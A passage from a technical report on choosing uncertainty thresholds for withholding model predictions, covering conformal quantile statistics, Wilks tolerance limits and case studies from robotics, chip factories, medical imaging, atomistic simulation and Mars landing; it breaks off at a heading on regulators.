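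With 1,000 validation cases, the 95th percentile threshold is the 951st smallest score and the 99th is the 991st. Using the 950th or 990th instead would make little difference. The choice matters more with 100 cases, because the 99th percentile threshold is then the largest score. Using the second largest would withhold 2/101 of new cases on average, about twice the intended 1%.

A 99th percentile threshold requires at least 99 cases. With 98 cases, the formula gives 98.01, which rounds up to 99, and there is no 99th score. A 95th percentile threshold requires at least 19 cases.

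*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* includes a code sample that does this calculation incorrectly. A misplaced bracket makes it divide by n before rounding up instead of afterwards. The rounded value is then 1 for any ordinary choice of percentile, so the code returns the largest score. Another sample in the same tutorial has the bracket in the right place.

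### How far the rate can drift

The formula fixes the average withholding rate over many validation sets. A user has only one set, and the threshold computed from it may be too high or too low.

The size of this variation doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a short proof, which replaces each score with the share of the population that scores at or below it. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, these shares behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The n numbers divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The withholding rate W is the total length of the n + 1 − k gaps above the threshold, which follows a Beta distribution:

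$$W \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n+1-k,\; k), \qquad \text{average } W = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1}$$

The last column of the table gives the range that contains W for 95% of validation sets.

| Validation cases | Percentile | Position of the threshold | Average withholding rate | Range of the rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 95th | 96th | 5.0% | 1.6–9.9% |
| 100 | 99th | 100th | 1.0% | 0.03–3.6% |
| 1,000 | 95th | 951st | 5.0% | 3.7–6.4% |
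| 1,000 | 99th | 991st | 1.0% | 0.5–1.7% |
| 10,000 | 95th | 9,501st | 5.0% | 4.6–5.4% |
| 10,000 | 99th | 9,901st | 1.0% | 0.8–1.2% |

If the threshold is set at the 99th percentile of 100 validation cases, one validation set in 20 gives a threshold that withholds more than about 3% of ordinary cases instead of the intended 1%.

*A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 validation cases for most purposes, based on a 90% level, where that many cases typically give a withholding rate between 8% and 12%. The relative precision of this rate depends mainly on how many validation cases lie above the threshold. With 1,000 cases, about 100 lie above the 90th percentile but only nine lie above the 99th, so a user who wants the same relative precision at the 99th percentile needs about 10,000 cases.

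The number of cases withheld in a particular batch varies even more. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the exact distribution of this number. If a user sets the 95th percentile from 1,000 cases and applies it to the next 1,000, the number withheld averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 10, so reviewers should be prepared for 70 cases. The standard deviation would be about 7 if the threshold's true withholding rate were exactly 5%.

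### Why 59 cases are enough for 95% confidence

A user with few reviewers may want to be confident that this particular threshold withholds at most 5% of ordinary cases. A guarantee on the average doesn't provide that, just as LEC's average guarantee on errors didn't certify any single threshold. Tolerance limits, which statisticians developed in the 1940s, do provide it. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) connects them to conformal thresholds.

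The simplest tolerance limit is the largest score in the sample. It lies below the true 95th percentile only if every score does, which happens with probability 0.95ⁿ. For 59 independent cases this is 4.8%, so the user can be 95% confident that the largest score is at or above the true 95th percentile. Nuclear engineers call this the 95/95 rule. For a share γ of the population and a confidence β, the requirement is

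$$1-\gamma^n \ge \beta$$

*Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) lists 299 cases as needed for the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, and 459 with 99% confidence. The 299 matches the earlier number of error-free accepted cases needed to certify a 1% error rate, because the calculation is the same, with a score above the threshold in place of an error.

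With more data, the user can set the threshold below the maximum score. The second largest of 93 scores and the third largest of 124 both give the same 95/95 guarantee. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula, which it credits to Wilks in 1941. For 1,000 cases, the formula selects the 962nd smallest score instead of the 951st. The user then withholds 3.9% of ordinary cases on average, and can be 95% confident that the rate does not exceed 5%.

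Blatman and colleagues say that Germany's nuclear safety institute introduced the rule to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) note in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* that it has since become common in the field. Engineers run a reactor simulation 59 times with randomly varied inputs and compare the highest value of an output, such as fuel temperature, with the safety limit. If that value is below the limit, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible runs would be too.

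An engineer who overestimates the 95th percentile of a reactor's temperature errs on the safe side, because the reactor looks more dangerous than it is. Overestimating that percentile for an uncertainty score sets the threshold too high, which lets more cases through. The 95/95 rule therefore protects reviewers from too much work, at greater risk to the people who rely on accepted predictions. A threshold set at the largest of 59 scores withholds only 1.7% of ordinary cases on average, and 45% of the time it withholds less than 1%.

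The maximum also varies a lot between samples. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* describes this as a remarkable weakness of the 95/95 method, because repeating the search often gives a higher limit. A second sample of 59 cases from the same population has exactly a 50% chance of doing so. A user who repeats the search and keeps the highest value will end up with a threshold that withholds hardly anything.

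A bound on the 95th percentile also gives little information about rarer cases. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes a thought experiment in which only one state in 100 clearly violates a safety limit. A random sample of 59 contains none of these states 55% of the time.

### Where 95% and 99% come from

The mathematics works for any percentile, and the 95th and 99th are popular more from habit, which comes partly from significance testing. In a 1925 textbook, the statistician Ronald Fisher called one in 20 a convenient limit for judging a deviation significant, and 5% and 1% became the usual levels. A 5% level made sense for a scientist who tested a few hypotheses a year, but a model may make thousands of predictions an hour.

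Factories use a similar kind of threshold. Control charts, which the engineer Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, signal a problem when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its usual average. Blatman and colleagues explain that the range within three standard deviations of the mean contains at least 95% of values for any distribution with a single peak. For a normal distribution, it contains 99.7%.

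Setting a threshold at a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean works poorly for skewed scores, because the share of values above it depends on the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution has 0.13% of its values more than three standard deviations above the mean, but an exponential distribution has 1.8%, about 14 times as many. A percentile threshold sets this share directly. Engineers who combine many sensor readings into a single measure of distance from normal operation often set a warning limit at its 95th percentile and an alarm limit at its 99th.

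In machine learning, the 95% also appears in a common measure of how well a score detects novel inputs. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive, and researchers disagree about this:

| Positive class | How the threshold is set | What FPR95 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | It accepts 95% of ordinary inputs | Share of novel inputs accepted |
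| Novel inputs | It withholds 95% of novel inputs | Share of ordinary inputs withheld |

Only the first version uses a quantile threshold as this report defines it. The second needs a collection of novel inputs, and its threshold can be far from the 95th percentile of ordinary scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) uses the second version. One of its best results for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from similar-looking novel images is an FPR95 of 34.5%, from a score based on the nearest training example. Catching 95% of the novel images with this score requires withholding more than a third of the ordinary ones. A user who withholds only 5% of ordinary images will catch far fewer novel images.

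### Percentiles as p-values

A significance test at the 5% level and a threshold at the 95th percentile can be the same procedure. The conformal p-value of a new case with score u is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of validation scores} \ge u}{n+1}$$

If 29 of 1,000 validation scores are at least as high as a new case's score, its p-value is (29 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or 3.0%. Withholding every case with a p-value of 5% or less gives the same decisions as withholding every case that scores above the 951st-lowest validation score. The formula that Novello and colleagues print has the inequality reversed for a score that is higher for novel inputs.

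P-values make different scores comparable, since a case with a p-value of 1% is equally unusual whether the score is ensemble spread or distance from the training data. They also show how far into the tail a withheld case lies, although with 1,000 validation cases they cannot fall below 0.1%.

A p-value of 3% means that about 3% of ordinary cases would score this high. It does not mean that the prediction has a 3% chance of being right, or that the input has a 97% chance of being novel. In the example, 31 of the 50 cases with the highest scores have correct predictions.

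The p-values of new cases are also linked, because they are all computed from the same validation set. If that set happens to contain few high scores, every new case looks more unusual than it should. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the p-values so that, with probability 1 − δ over the validation set, they are valid at every threshold at once. This lets a user choose the percentile after looking at the scores.

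The adjustment loosens the guarantee. For a single threshold at the 951st of 1,000 scores, the user can be 95% confident that the withholding rate is at most 6.2%. If the guarantee has to cover all thresholds, the Simes correction, one of the adjustments Novello and colleagues describe, raises a p-value of 5% to about 7.4%. A cruder adjustment raises it to 9.3%.

Novello and colleagues checked how much the withholding rate varies with the validation set, using about 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They split these into 53 validation sets of 10,000, used each to set a threshold at a p-value of 10%, and measured the withholding rate on all the others. The 53 rates closely matched the predicted Beta distribution, under which 95% of rates fall between about 9.4% and 10.6%.

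Novello and colleagues then applied the adjustment to published tests of novelty detectors. These tests measure the false positive rate on a finite set of ordinary images, so a detector can look better than it is. For 18 detectors trained on three image data sets, they replaced each measured rate with an upper bound that holds with 99% confidence.

FPR95 rose by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points. For the nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10, it rose from 34.5% to 36.7%. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random novel image scores higher than a random ordinary one, fell by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Novello and colleagues point out that new methods are often claimed to be the best by a fraction of a point. However, the correction is similar for all the detectors, so it barely changes their ranking.

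The corrections were much larger on smaller data sets. In one collection of anomaly-detection tests, correcting at 95% confidence lowered the area under the curve for a nearest-neighbour method on fraud data from 0.93 to 0.68. A user who picks a detector from such a test knows little about how it will perform.

The correction covers only the sample of ordinary cases. The novel cases are also a sample, so a detector that catches 95% of one collection of novel images may catch a much smaller share of another.

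### A threshold in a robot's safety filter

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a quantile threshold to stop robots from entering situations their models have not learned. The robot has a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of an action. A separate ensemble of five or ten networks makes the same prediction, and the uncertainty score measures how much their predictions differ beyond the noise each network predicts. If the score exceeds the threshold, the safety filter treats the predicted situation as a failure and replaces actions that lead to it with safer ones.

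Successive steps of a robot's movement are too similar to count as separate validation cases, so Seo and colleagues calibrated on whole trajectories:

1. For each recorded trajectory, they took the 95th percentile of its uncertainty scores.
2. They sorted these values and took the one at position ⌈0.95(N + 1)⌉, where N is the number of trajectories. With 100 trajectories, this is the 96th.

On average over validation sets, at least 95% of new trajectories from the same source then have at least 95% of their steps at or below the threshold. Up to 9.75% of all ordinary steps can still exceed it, since this might include every step in the remaining 5% of trajectories and 5% of the steps in the others. Seo and colleagues also considered using each trajectory's highest score in the first stage of the calculation, but in practice that made the threshold too high, and the filter missed novel situations.

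They tested the choice of threshold on a simulated car that had to avoid a region absent from its training data:

| Threshold | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calibrated | 5% | 93% |
| 0.3 higher | 56% | 99% |
| 0.3 lower | 3% | 85% |

The calibrated threshold gave the best balance, although the calibration used no examples of failure. No theorem guarantees this result. The threshold presumably worked because the networks disagreed sharply about the unfamiliar region, so scores there were well above those for familiar inputs and the threshold fell between them.

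In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Without a filter, it failed in 41% of 1,000 trials. A filter that recognised only known kinds of failure reduced this to 30%, and adding the uncertainty threshold reduced it to 20%. The arm also ran out of time in 8% of trials instead of 1%, because the full filter overrode 38% of its actions. That share can be far above 5% because the filter also reacts to known kinds of failure, and because the arm's own actions often led towards danger.

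The team also tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game of pulling blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. It fell again in 82% of the replays with the simpler filter and in 8% with the full one. For this task they had only 30 calibration trajectories, and they allowed 10% of trajectories to exceed the limit instead of 5%. With so few calibration trajectories, the actual share exceeding the limit could easily be anywhere from 2% to 22%.

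Seo and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only situations like those in the training data. But they also argue that a step above the threshold can reliably count as novel, because ordinary steps rarely score so high. That argument works only if novel situations are fairly common. If 1% of steps are novel and all of them exceed the threshold, along with 5% of the ordinary ones, then 83% of the steps above the threshold are ordinary.

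### What can go wrong with the percentile

A threshold set at a percentile of the training scores is usually too low for new cases. If the 95th percentile of the training scores is only the 80th percentile of scores in use, the user will withhold 20% of cases instead of 5%. This mistake shows up quickly because reviewers receive more cases than expected.

Faulty cases in the validation set push the threshold up. People may not notice, because a higher threshold means less work. Suppose a broken sensor produced 2% of the validation cases, and these have the highest scores. The 95th percentile threshold withholds all of them and only about 3% of the ordinary cases. The 99th percentile threshold falls in the middle of the broken-sensor cases, so it accepts half of them and withholds no ordinary cases.

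The user should remove faulty cases based on evidence other than their scores, such as the sensor's maintenance log. Deleting the highest scores because they look suspicious removes the tail that the percentile is supposed to measure.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that the Beta distribution is exact only when no scores are tied. With ties, the user may withhold far fewer cases than intended. Suppose ten networks each predict a label, the score is the number of networks whose prediction differs from the majority's, and 8% of validation cases share the highest score. The 95th percentile is then that highest score, and no validation case exceeds it, so the rule withholds none. Withholding all the tied cases would give a rate of 8%. To reach 5%, the user can withhold each tied case with probability 5/8, or add a second score to break the ties.

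**Correlated cases.** A thousand video frames at ten frames a second cover less than two minutes, perhaps of one street in one kind of weather. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) treats the Beta distribution as a benchmark for independent cases and measures how far other data depart from it. In an extreme case, if 1,000 frames come from 20 scenes and the 50 frames in each scene are nearly identical, the user has only about 20 independent cases. The threshold is then roughly the score of the most uncertain scene, and one time in 20 it withholds more than 14% of new scenes.

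**Very high percentiles.** The 99.9th percentile needs at least 999 validation cases and the 99.99th at least 9,999. With fewer, the user has to assume a shape for the tail and extrapolate. A common method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above some high but well-measured level t. If a share ζ of cases exceeds t and the user wants to withhold a share p, the threshold is

$$\tau = t + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{p}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

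where σ is the scale of the tail and ξ describes how slowly it thins out. When ξ is zero, the second term becomes σ ln(ζ/p).

Suppose t is the 95th percentile of 1,000 scores and the user wants the 99.99th. The 99.99th percentile is 6.2σ above t if ξ is 0, and 12.3σ above t if ξ is 0.2. About 50 scores lie above t, and an estimate of ξ from 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.15. That is too imprecise to choose reliably between these two thresholds, even though one is about twice as far from t as the other.

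Fitting a normal distribution instead can be worse. Blatman and colleagues drew thousands of small samples from a skewed distribution and used a normal fit to estimate how often values exceed a limit. The true share was 5%, but about 70% of the estimates were too low. A correction for sampling error reduced the share of low estimates to 17% for samples of ten and 25% for samples of 30. The larger samples did worse because the correction shrinks as the sample grows, while the normal distribution still doesn't match the skewed data.

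### Thousands of decisions an hour

A camera system that scores ten frames a second scores 36,000 an hour. Even if nothing unusual happens, it withholds about 360 of them with a 99th percentile threshold and 1,800 with a 95th. If the 99th percentile comes from 1,000 independent validation frames, the 360 could be anywhere from about 170 to 610.

High scores tend to come in runs, so there are fewer interruptions than frames above the threshold. If each run lasts two seconds, the 360 frames make up 18 interruptions, which is still one every three or four minutes for a human supervisor.

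An operator who can tolerate only one withheld frame an hour can withhold no more than one frame in 36,000, which puts the threshold at roughly the 99.997th percentile. Estimating that percentile directly takes 35,999 independent frames, and successive video frames are far from independent.

The alternative is to calibrate on hours instead of frames. The operator records the highest score in each of 19 ordinary hours and sets the threshold at the largest of the 19. If the hours are exchangeable, the next one has a 5% chance of containing at least one withheld frame. But this threshold depends on the highest-scoring frame in 19 hours of video, and Seo and colleagues found that using the highest score of each trajectory let too many novel situations through.

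## How have the two kinds of threshold been used in factories, clinics and simulation?

Many working systems combine the two kinds of threshold or set a cut-off in some other way. An early example comes from chip factories, which measure only some of their wafers, often one in a cassette of 25. Virtual metrology predicts the measurements of the other wafers from data on the machine that processed them.

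### Two thresholds for one wafer

*Evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2008) gives each prediction two scores. The reliance index measures how closely two models agree, and the similarity index measures how far the machine's data lie from past data. The formulas are in a patent on the method, *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system*.

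A neural network and a linear regression each predict the measurement, in units of the standard deviation of past measurements. The reliance index is the overlap between two normal curves of width one, centred on the two predictions. If the predictions are a distance d apart, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the index is

$$\mathrm{RI} = 2\,\big[1-\Phi(d/2)\big]$$

The index is 1 when the two models' predictions agree exactly and close to 0 when they are far apart. The engineer sets the largest tolerable error as a percentage of the average measurement, and the threshold is the value of the index when the predictions differ by exactly that much. In the patent's example, a 3% limit gives a threshold of 0.567.

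The index therefore exceeds 0.567 exactly when the two predictions differ by less than 3% of the average measurement. Engineers could compare the difference with that limit directly, without using the curves. But the difference doesn't show how wrong either model is. When it exceeds 3%, at least one prediction must be off by more than 1.5%, but that may be the regression's, which nobody intends to use. Both predictions may also be wrong by the same amount and still agree.

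The similarity index is meant to compensate for this weakness. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of readings lies from the historical average while allowing for readings that normally rise and fall together. By default, its threshold is two to three times the largest index value in the training data. In the example, the largest value was about 5, so the engineers chose 15.

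This rule resembles a quantile threshold because it needs no labels and starts from the top of the observed scores. Multiplying the maximum, however, puts the threshold above all those scores, so nobody can read from them what share of ordinary wafers it will withhold. The patent does not derive the multiplier. The figure of 5 also cannot come directly from the printed formula, which gives squared distances that average almost 24 with 100 training cases and 24 process parameters. A factory that used the printed formula with a threshold of 15 would withhold most of its ordinary wafers.

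The system shows the two results as a coloured light:

| Light | Do the models agree? | Are the machine data familiar? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Yes | Yes | The prediction is reliable |
| Blue | Yes | No | Check the unusual readings before trusting it |
| Yellow | No | Yes | The prediction may be wrong, or the regression may be |
| Red | No | No | The prediction is unreliable |

In the patent's example, 21 of 24 wafers got a green light, one got a blue light and two got red lights. Nobody had measured these 24 wafers, so the example cannot show whether the rejected predictions were wrong or the accepted ones right. Choi and colleagues did not count wrongly accepted or rejected predictions in their later semiconductor test either.

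### Percentiles and caps in hospital models

Upadhyay, Bade and colleagues (2023), in *Hypuc*, used a quantile threshold for a model that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The model estimates a patient's age, time until death, blood potassium and ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat). It also predicts a standard deviation σ̂ for each estimate, which the researchers correct on validation data. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the resulting normal distribution:

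$$u = \log\sqrt{2\pi e\,\hat\sigma^2}$$

Entropy rises whenever σ̂ does, so a percentile of one withholds the same cases as that percentile of the other.

Upadhyay and colleagues had at least 100,000 validation recordings for each quantity. If those recordings were independent, a threshold at the 95th percentile would withhold between about 4.9% and 5.1% of ordinary cases. The true range is somewhat wider because many patients contributed several recordings. The researchers tried several percentiles without settling on one. The average error of accepted predictions kept falling as they lowered the threshold and flagged more cases for experts, so the results gave no reason to choose any particular threshold.

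The researchers could have based the threshold on an error limit. The paper takes 3.5 to 5.0 millimoles per litre as the normal range for potassium, so an error of 1 millimole per litre could hide a dangerous excess. The validation recordings came with blood tests, so the researchers could have counted such errors at each threshold. The results might have been discouraging, because the model's 95% intervals for potassium had an average length of 3.1, apparently in the same units, which is about twice the width of the normal range. A rule that accepted only intervals narrow enough to tell normal from high potassium would probably withhold predictions for most patients.

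In *Prognosis Prediction in Covid-19 Patients from Lab Tests and X-ray Data* (2020), Gerevini, Maroldi and colleagues instead set a maximum withholding rate and searched for the best threshold below it. Their models predicted which patients at a hospital in Brescia, Italy, would die during the first wave of the pandemic. Each model gave probabilities of death and survival, and the larger served as its confidence.

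The algorithm starts at the lowest confidence in the validation data and raises the threshold in small steps. At each step it calculates the F2 score of the remaining predictions. This score combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall, so missed deaths count for more than false alarms. The algorithm stops once it would withhold predictions for 25% of patients and returns the threshold with the best score so far. Unlike a quantile threshold, which always withholds a fixed share, this one can withhold fewer predictions if withholding more doesn't improve the score.

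The cap applied only to the validation data. On 12 test sets, covering six points in the hospital stay and two phases of the epidemic, the models withheld predictions for between 9.8% and 26.1% of patients. The threshold raised the F2 score in 11 of the 12 sets and lowered it from 80.4% to 75.3% in the other. A threshold that scores best on a few hundred patients may not be best for new patients. The F2 score also excludes patients whose predictions were withheld, so deaths among them do not lower it.

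### Youden's index and retinal photographs

A developer can also choose a threshold by weighing the errors it catches against the correct predictions it withholds. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired Open Set Learning for Retinal Anomaly Identification*, did this for a model that sorts photographs of the retina into nine categories, one of them normal. On 2,008 validation photographs, they looked for the threshold that maximised

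$$2 \times \frac{\text{wrong predictions withheld}}{\text{all wrong predictions}} \;-\; \frac{\text{correct predictions withheld}}{\text{all correct predictions}}$$

and found it at an uncertainty score of 0.1158. Without the factor of two, this is Youden's index, a common way to choose cut-offs for medical tests.

Youden's index seems to avoid the question of costs, but it implies an answer. Let e be the model's overall error rate. Withholding one more case with a risk r of error raises the share of errors caught in proportion to r/e, and the share of correct predictions withheld in proportion to (1 − r)/(1 − e). The index therefore improves whenever

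$$r > e$$

With the factor of two, the condition is r > e/(2 − e), or roughly half the overall error rate.

In the example of 1,000 cases, the overall error rate is 4.4%, so Youden's index withholds cases with a risk above 4.4% and the doubled version withholds those above 2.2%. Of the example's six thresholds, the one that accepts 800 cases is best by both measures. By Chow's rule, a user of Youden's index is treating a missed error as equivalent to about 23 reviews, and a user of the doubled version is treating it as equivalent to about 44. As with a percentile, these implied values change with the model, and halving its errors would double both.

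The retinal model made few errors on familiar photographs, so its threshold was strict. If its error rate on the validation photographs was about 2.5%, a guess based on its test results, one missed error counted as much as about 80 reviews. The table shows the results on three test sets, including the F1 score, which combines precision and recall with equal weight, averaged over the nine categories.

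| Test photographs | Correct predictions withheld | Wrong predictions withheld | F1, all photographs | F1, accepted only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same source as the training data | 8.1% | 1.7% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Public collection from another source | 15.4% | 7.8% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| Early or ambiguous signs of disease | 30.1% | 17.5% | 77.2% | 91.9% |

In the familiar set, 83% of the withheld predictions were correct. Wang, Lin and colleagues list the extra work for ophthalmologists as a limitation, but any threshold chosen as if one missed error were as bad as dozens of reviews will withhold many correct predictions.

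They also tested photographs of diseases outside the nine categories, for which any diagnosis the model gives is wrong. The threshold withheld the model's diagnosis for 87% of them in one collection and 82% in another, and the model diagnosed the rest with apparently low uncertainty. The validation set contained no such diseases, so they could not affect the choice of threshold.

### Chest X-rays and a required sensitivity

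In screening, the requirement is often on sensitivity, the share of sick patients that a system finds. For example, some software now scores how abnormal each chest X-ray looks, reports those that score below the threshold as normal on its own, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. A missed error here is an abnormal image reported as normal.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies have reached sensitivities above 99% by choosing thresholds for this purpose. The specificity, the share of normal images that the software classifies as normal, was then only 28% to 67%, so radiologists still had to read the other normal images.

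High sensitivity does not ensure that few of the normal reports are wrong. If a share π of patients have an abnormal image, the accepted-error rate is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{sensitivity})}{\pi\,(1-\text{sensitivity}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{specificity}}$$

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and listed the numbers of correct and wrong results in each. The last column below is calculated from those numbers, most of which the reviewers had to reconstruct from published rates.

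| Images | Abnormal images in the data | Sensitivity | Reported as normal | Abnormal among those |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 99.1% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Singapore hospital | 61% | 97.6% | 28.6% | 5.0% |
| Hospitals and general practices in Kent, England | 50% | 99.4% | 39.3% | 0.8% |
| Health screening in South Korea | 11% | 97.2% | 42.9% | 0.7% |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 96.2% | 71.5% | 0.08% |
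| General population in India | 0.3% | 66.7% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

The Danish software found 99.1% of abnormal images, but one in 13 of its normal reports was wrong. The Indian software missed a third of abnormal images, but only one in 1,000 of its normal reports was wrong because few people in that population had abnormal images. Both measures are needed because the accepted-error rate matters to a patient with a normal report, and sensitivity matters to a health service that wants to find disease.

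The Danish study counted chronic changes and variations in anatomy as abnormal, so a missed case was not necessarily serious. Vasilev and colleagues say that software could report 28% of the study's images alone, but that figure is the software's specificity. By their counts, the software reported 130 of 1,529 images as normal, or 8.5%. They conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use, although they rated five of the 11 studies at high risk of bias.

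Reaching a fixed sensitivity can require many extra alerts if the last few abnormal images are hard to find. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025) therefore describes a way to balance sensitivity against the alert rate, the share of images that the software flags. The researchers plotted sensitivity against alert rate for each of several findings, including collapsed lungs and nodules, and chose the threshold from the slope of the curve, which shows how much sensitivity each additional alert adds. This method is similar to Chow's comparison of errors with reviews, and it gave separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients.

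Hospitals cannot always choose the threshold themselves. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) evaluated commercial software that scores eight findings from 1 to 100 and flags scores above 50. The manufacturer had fixed this threshold and the software hid lower scores, so the researchers could measure performance at 50 but could not test whether a lower threshold would suit their 920 patients better.

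### Forces between atoms

Scientists simulate materials by calculating the force on every atom and moving the atoms in tiny steps. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train neural networks to imitate them. When the network's uncertainty for an arrangement of atoms is too high, the simulation can run the slow calculation and add the result to the training data.

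Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, set separate limits for the error and the uncertainty score, which is the standard deviation of eight networks' predictions of a force. For each pair of limits, they measured recall (the share of unacceptable errors that the threshold catches) and precision (the share of withheld predictions that are unacceptable).

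Separate limits were necessary because the networks agreed with one another much more closely than with the true forces. For an aluminium surface, the error was typically about ten times the score. Kahle and Zipoli drew a line above 90% of the points on a plot of error against score. Its slope is the 90th percentile of the ratio of error to score, the same kind of ratio that conformal prediction uses to set the width of an interval. Dividing an error limit by the slope gives a threshold, shown here for a limit of 100 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, a unit of force):

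| System | Error as a multiple of the score, 90th percentile | Threshold for a limit of 100 meV/Å |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aluminium surface | 14 | 7 |
| Liquid water | 7.7 | 13 |
| Benzene molecule | 1.4 | 71 |

A threshold for benzene would therefore be about ten times too high for aluminium. Covering every point instead of 90% would require a ratio of 62 for aluminium. For water no ratio is large enough, because some predictions had a score of zero and were still wrong. (In discussing aluminium, Kahle and Zipoli write that the uncertainty threshold must be far above the error limit, but their own inequality requires it to be far below.)

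Low thresholds caught nearly all the large errors but also withheld many accurate predictions. For aluminium at 1,500 K, hotter than anything in the training data, choosing cases by uncertainty was hardly better than choosing them at random. Choosing by uncertainty helped more for water and benzene. Kahle and Zipoli advise users to calibrate the threshold on validation data for each system.

Their rule withholds a whole arrangement of atoms if even one force score is above the threshold. The aluminium arrangements had 295 atoms, each with a force in three directions, so each arrangement had 885 scores. Even with the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual scores, an ordinary arrangement would have about nine scores above it, so the rule would withhold nearly every arrangement.

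Fonea, Peles and colleagues (2025) used a quantile threshold in *Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Models in Atomistic Simulations*. They trained 25 networks on random samples of the same data and measured how much the networks' predictions varied. This method doesn't change the network's design, so it also works with a model whose inner workings are hidden, as long as the user can retrain it. They set the threshold to flag the top 2.5% of scores on data from the temperature used in training.

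The plain spread failed to recognise unfamiliar temperatures. Atoms in a cold metal experience weaker forces, and the networks' predictions then vary less, even when the networks have only seen hot metal. Fonea and colleagues therefore divided the spread by the average size of the predicted forces. With this relative score, the threshold withheld almost everything from a new temperature:

| Metal | Training temperature | New temperature | New cases withheld | Average error, training temperature (eV/Å) | Average error, new temperature (eV/Å) |
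|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sodium | 300 K | 2,000 K | 99% | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Sodium | 2,000 K | 300 K | 100% | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Aluminium | 300 K | 2,000 K | 97% | 0.012 | 0.097 |
| Aluminium | 2,000 K | 300 K | 100% | 0.050 | 0.017 |

Withholding predictions made sense for models trained only on cold metal, since their errors were eight or nine times as large on hot metal. But models trained on hot metal made smaller errors on cold metal, and the threshold withheld all of those predictions too. For aluminium, the errors were smaller even relative to the forces. A scientist with an error limit of 0.05 eV/Å would have run many unnecessary quantum calculations.

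The relative score was good at detecting novelty but, as Fonea and colleagues acknowledge, poor at predicting error. The plain spread was better at predicting error than at detecting novelty, at least for the models trained on hot metal, whose spread and error both fell on cold metal. Novelty and error can also coincide. When Fonea and colleagues applied a model of solid aluminium to a slab with exposed surfaces, both the relative score and the error were highest for the surface atoms.

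### Landing sites on Mars

In *Bayesian Deep Learning for Segmentation for Autonomous Safe Planetary Landing*, Tomita, Skinner and Ho (2021) set the threshold at the mean uncertainty score of the validation data. Their network labels every pixel of a terrain map as safe or unsafe for a spacecraft to land on. They trained and tested it on simulated laser scans of real Martian terrain.

The share of cases accepted by a threshold set at the mean score depends on how the scores are distributed. On test maps with as much sensor noise as the training maps, this threshold accepted 64% of pixels. The researchers also tried thresholds at various percentiles of the validation scores and compared them with a copy of a conventional algorithm developed for NASA. The next table gives results for scans with somewhat more noise. Safe pixels that the system withheld count as not found.

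| Method | Pixels labelled safe that are safe | Safe pixels found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Network without a threshold | 63.3% | 95.1% |
| Mean validation score | 92.3% | 73.8% |
| 50th percentile | 97.8% | 55.1% |
| 40th percentile | 99.1% | 44.2% |
| Conventional algorithm | 98.0% | 48.5% |

With the mean as the threshold, 97% of all accepted labels were right, but one in 13 pixels labelled safe was unsafe. The overall figure is misleading because it includes pixels labelled unsafe, where a spacecraft would never land. A lander needs only one good site, so the model can withhold labels for most of the map, and the 40th percentile looks like a much better threshold than the mean. But that comparison uses the test maps, so anyone who chose the percentile this way would need new maps to confirm its error rate.

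Tomita and colleagues also warn against calculating the threshold from the map the spacecraft is about to use. If the threshold were that map's mean, some pixels would always pass, even if the network were very uncertain about all of them.

### What regulators ask for

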